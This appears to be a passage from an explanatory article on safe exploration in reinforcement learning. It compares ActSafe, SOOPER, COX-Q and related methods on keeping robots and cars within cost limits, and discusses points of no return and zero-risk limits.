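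During this expansion phase, ActSafe ignores the reward and picks the safe policy whose trips would give the most information about the environment. It does this because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a learner that only maximises reward might never gather the data needed to reach it. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the limit and the final policy is close to the best one the expansion could reach. The best reachable policy may not be the best safe policy overall. For example, if medium speeds cause too many bumps, the robot will never discover that high speeds are safe. The proof requires smooth dynamics with known bounds on how quickly costs and next states can change.

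As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on two standard tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with ten episodes of exploration each. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, unlike a version that ignored the model's uncertainty. It also ended with a lower reward, which they attribute to its pessimism.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces its model with neural networks, to which the proof doesn't apply. An untrained network can't predict danger, so every method first had 200,000 steps of practice in which safety violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe violated the limits much less than the other methods but got slightly lower reward than the best of them. A real robot would have to do this practice somewhere crashes are harmless.

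### Handing control back mid-episode

ActSafe decides whether a policy is safe before the episode begins. SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, can change its mind during the episode. It needs a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or on old records, which acts as the baseline. A more ambitious policy controls the robot, and before each action SOOPER checks whether

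cost so far + estimated cost of this action and of following the prior afterwards < b.

If the sum is too high, the prior chooses the action instead. The paper also discounts later costs. Suppose the robot has bumped into one thing. If taking a proposed shortcut and then following the prior would add at most 1.5 bumps, the total is at most 2.5 and the robot takes the shortcut. If the estimate is 2.2 bumps, the total is 3.2 and the prior chooses the action.

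The check includes the estimated cost of finishing with the prior policy, so when an action passes, the learner can still hand control to that policy at the next step and expect to stay within the limit. This is safe only if the estimate is pessimistic, so SOOPER adds a penalty at every step where its model is uncertain.

SOOPER also plans ahead to avoid needing the prior. It trains the new policy in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the prior would take over. The policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from that point. Suppose a narrow gap leads to a reward of 10, but there is so little data about the gap that the prior would take over and earn only 4. A wider route earns 7 without any intervention, so the robot takes it. If later data show that the gap is safe, the prior no longer takes over there, and the robot switches to the gap.

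SOOPER gives the robot a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which encourages it to collect data there. It can therefore widen the range of safe behaviour while the robot pursues reward, whereas ActSafe does this in a separate phase.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the limit. They also bound the regret over all of learning, whereas ActSafe's reward guarantee covers only the final policy. After N episodes, the regret bound is of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. They describe this as sublinear, which requires Γ to grow more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does for very smooth dynamics but may not for rougher ones.

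The proof assumes that the prior's expected cost from every state is no higher than the best policy's. This requires much more than a good safety record. A prior that drives carefully on ordinary roads may be unable to handle a skid, and the ambitious policy might cause one.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained priors under altered dynamics and then continued learning under the true ones. Across five tasks with five runs each, SOOPER stayed within the limits throughout. Its final reward was at least as high as that of every competing method that also did so. It also met the limit in a task with camera images and in one where the prior came from 2 million recorded steps. The researchers usually checked the limit against an average over 128 trips, so individual trips may have exceeded it.

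SOOPER also trained a remote-controlled race car directly on the track, where the car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit.

### Limiting exploration without a guarantee

Many practical methods have neither a safe prior nor a model of the environment. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents one such method, COX-Q, which learns from all its past data and limits how far each exploratory action departs from the current policy. If the cost limit is 10, the estimated cost is 8 and a full exploratory step would add 4, COX-Q takes half the step. When the estimate is already above the limit, it looks for a direction that improves reward without raising cost.

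Staying within the limit depends entirely on the cost estimates. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, COX-Q underestimated them early in training and exceeded the limit. The researchers identify this bias, rather than the exploration rule, as the main obstacle in such tasks.

They also trained five methods on three simulated driving scenarios with a safety limit close to zero, using one run of 512,000 steps per scenario. The table sums the results across the three scenarios, and its training figures exclude the first 5,120 steps.

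| Method | Collisions and off-road events in training | Collisions in testing | Timeouts in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| ORAC variant | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions in testing and rarely got stuck, but it had more than 4,500 accidents during training. That is acceptable in a simulator. On a real road, a method like SOOPER would be the more natural choice if a trustworthy prior were available.

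### States with no way back

A fallback policy helps only if it takes over in time. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall on a road too narrow to swerve, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that violate no constraint now, from a policy's feasible set, the states from which that policy will never violate one. The car is in the safe set but outside every policy's feasible set, so a monitor that only checks for current violations would raise no alarm until the crash.

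SOOPER's check looks further ahead, because the cost of following the prior includes any crash that the model predicts. If the model predicts braking accurately, the prior takes over early enough. But the learner can't safely find the point of no return by crossing it, so it has to predict that point from data collected elsewhere. If all the data come from dry roads and the model is overconfident about icy ones, the check will let the learner keep control after the prior can no longer prevent a crash.

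Many methods avoid this problem by assumption. CUCRL2, for example, assumes that no damage is permanent. SOOPER resets the system before each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem. They also criticise an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that works in any state. A car has no such action, and after a crash somebody has to repair or replace it before the next episode can begin.

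An operator's cost measure can also rank a worse outcome as safer. If the delivery robot's cost is its number of bumps, and a fall down the stairs counts as one bump and ends the episode, then falling immediately has a lower cost than completing a trip with three light bumps. To avoid this, the operator can assign the fall a much higher cost or a separate limit.

Even a limit of 0.01 falls per episode allows an average of ten falls in 1,000 episodes. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that if the agent must never enter an unsafe state, the limit should be zero, and that any other number is an arbitrary choice of acceptable risk.

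A limit of zero leaves no safety margin. Costs can't be negative, so no policy can stay below the limit, which makes m zero and the factor H²/m² infinite. The mixing rule also never selects a new policy whose upper bound w is above zero, because with b = 0 and a baseline that never falls, it gives the baseline a probability of w/w = 1.

Data alone can never bring the upper bound on the chance of a fall to zero. After 1,000 trips without a fall, the 95% upper bound is still about 0.3% per trip. To try anything new under a zero limit, the learner needs knowledge that rules out a fall completely, such as a map of the stairs and a barrier in front of them.
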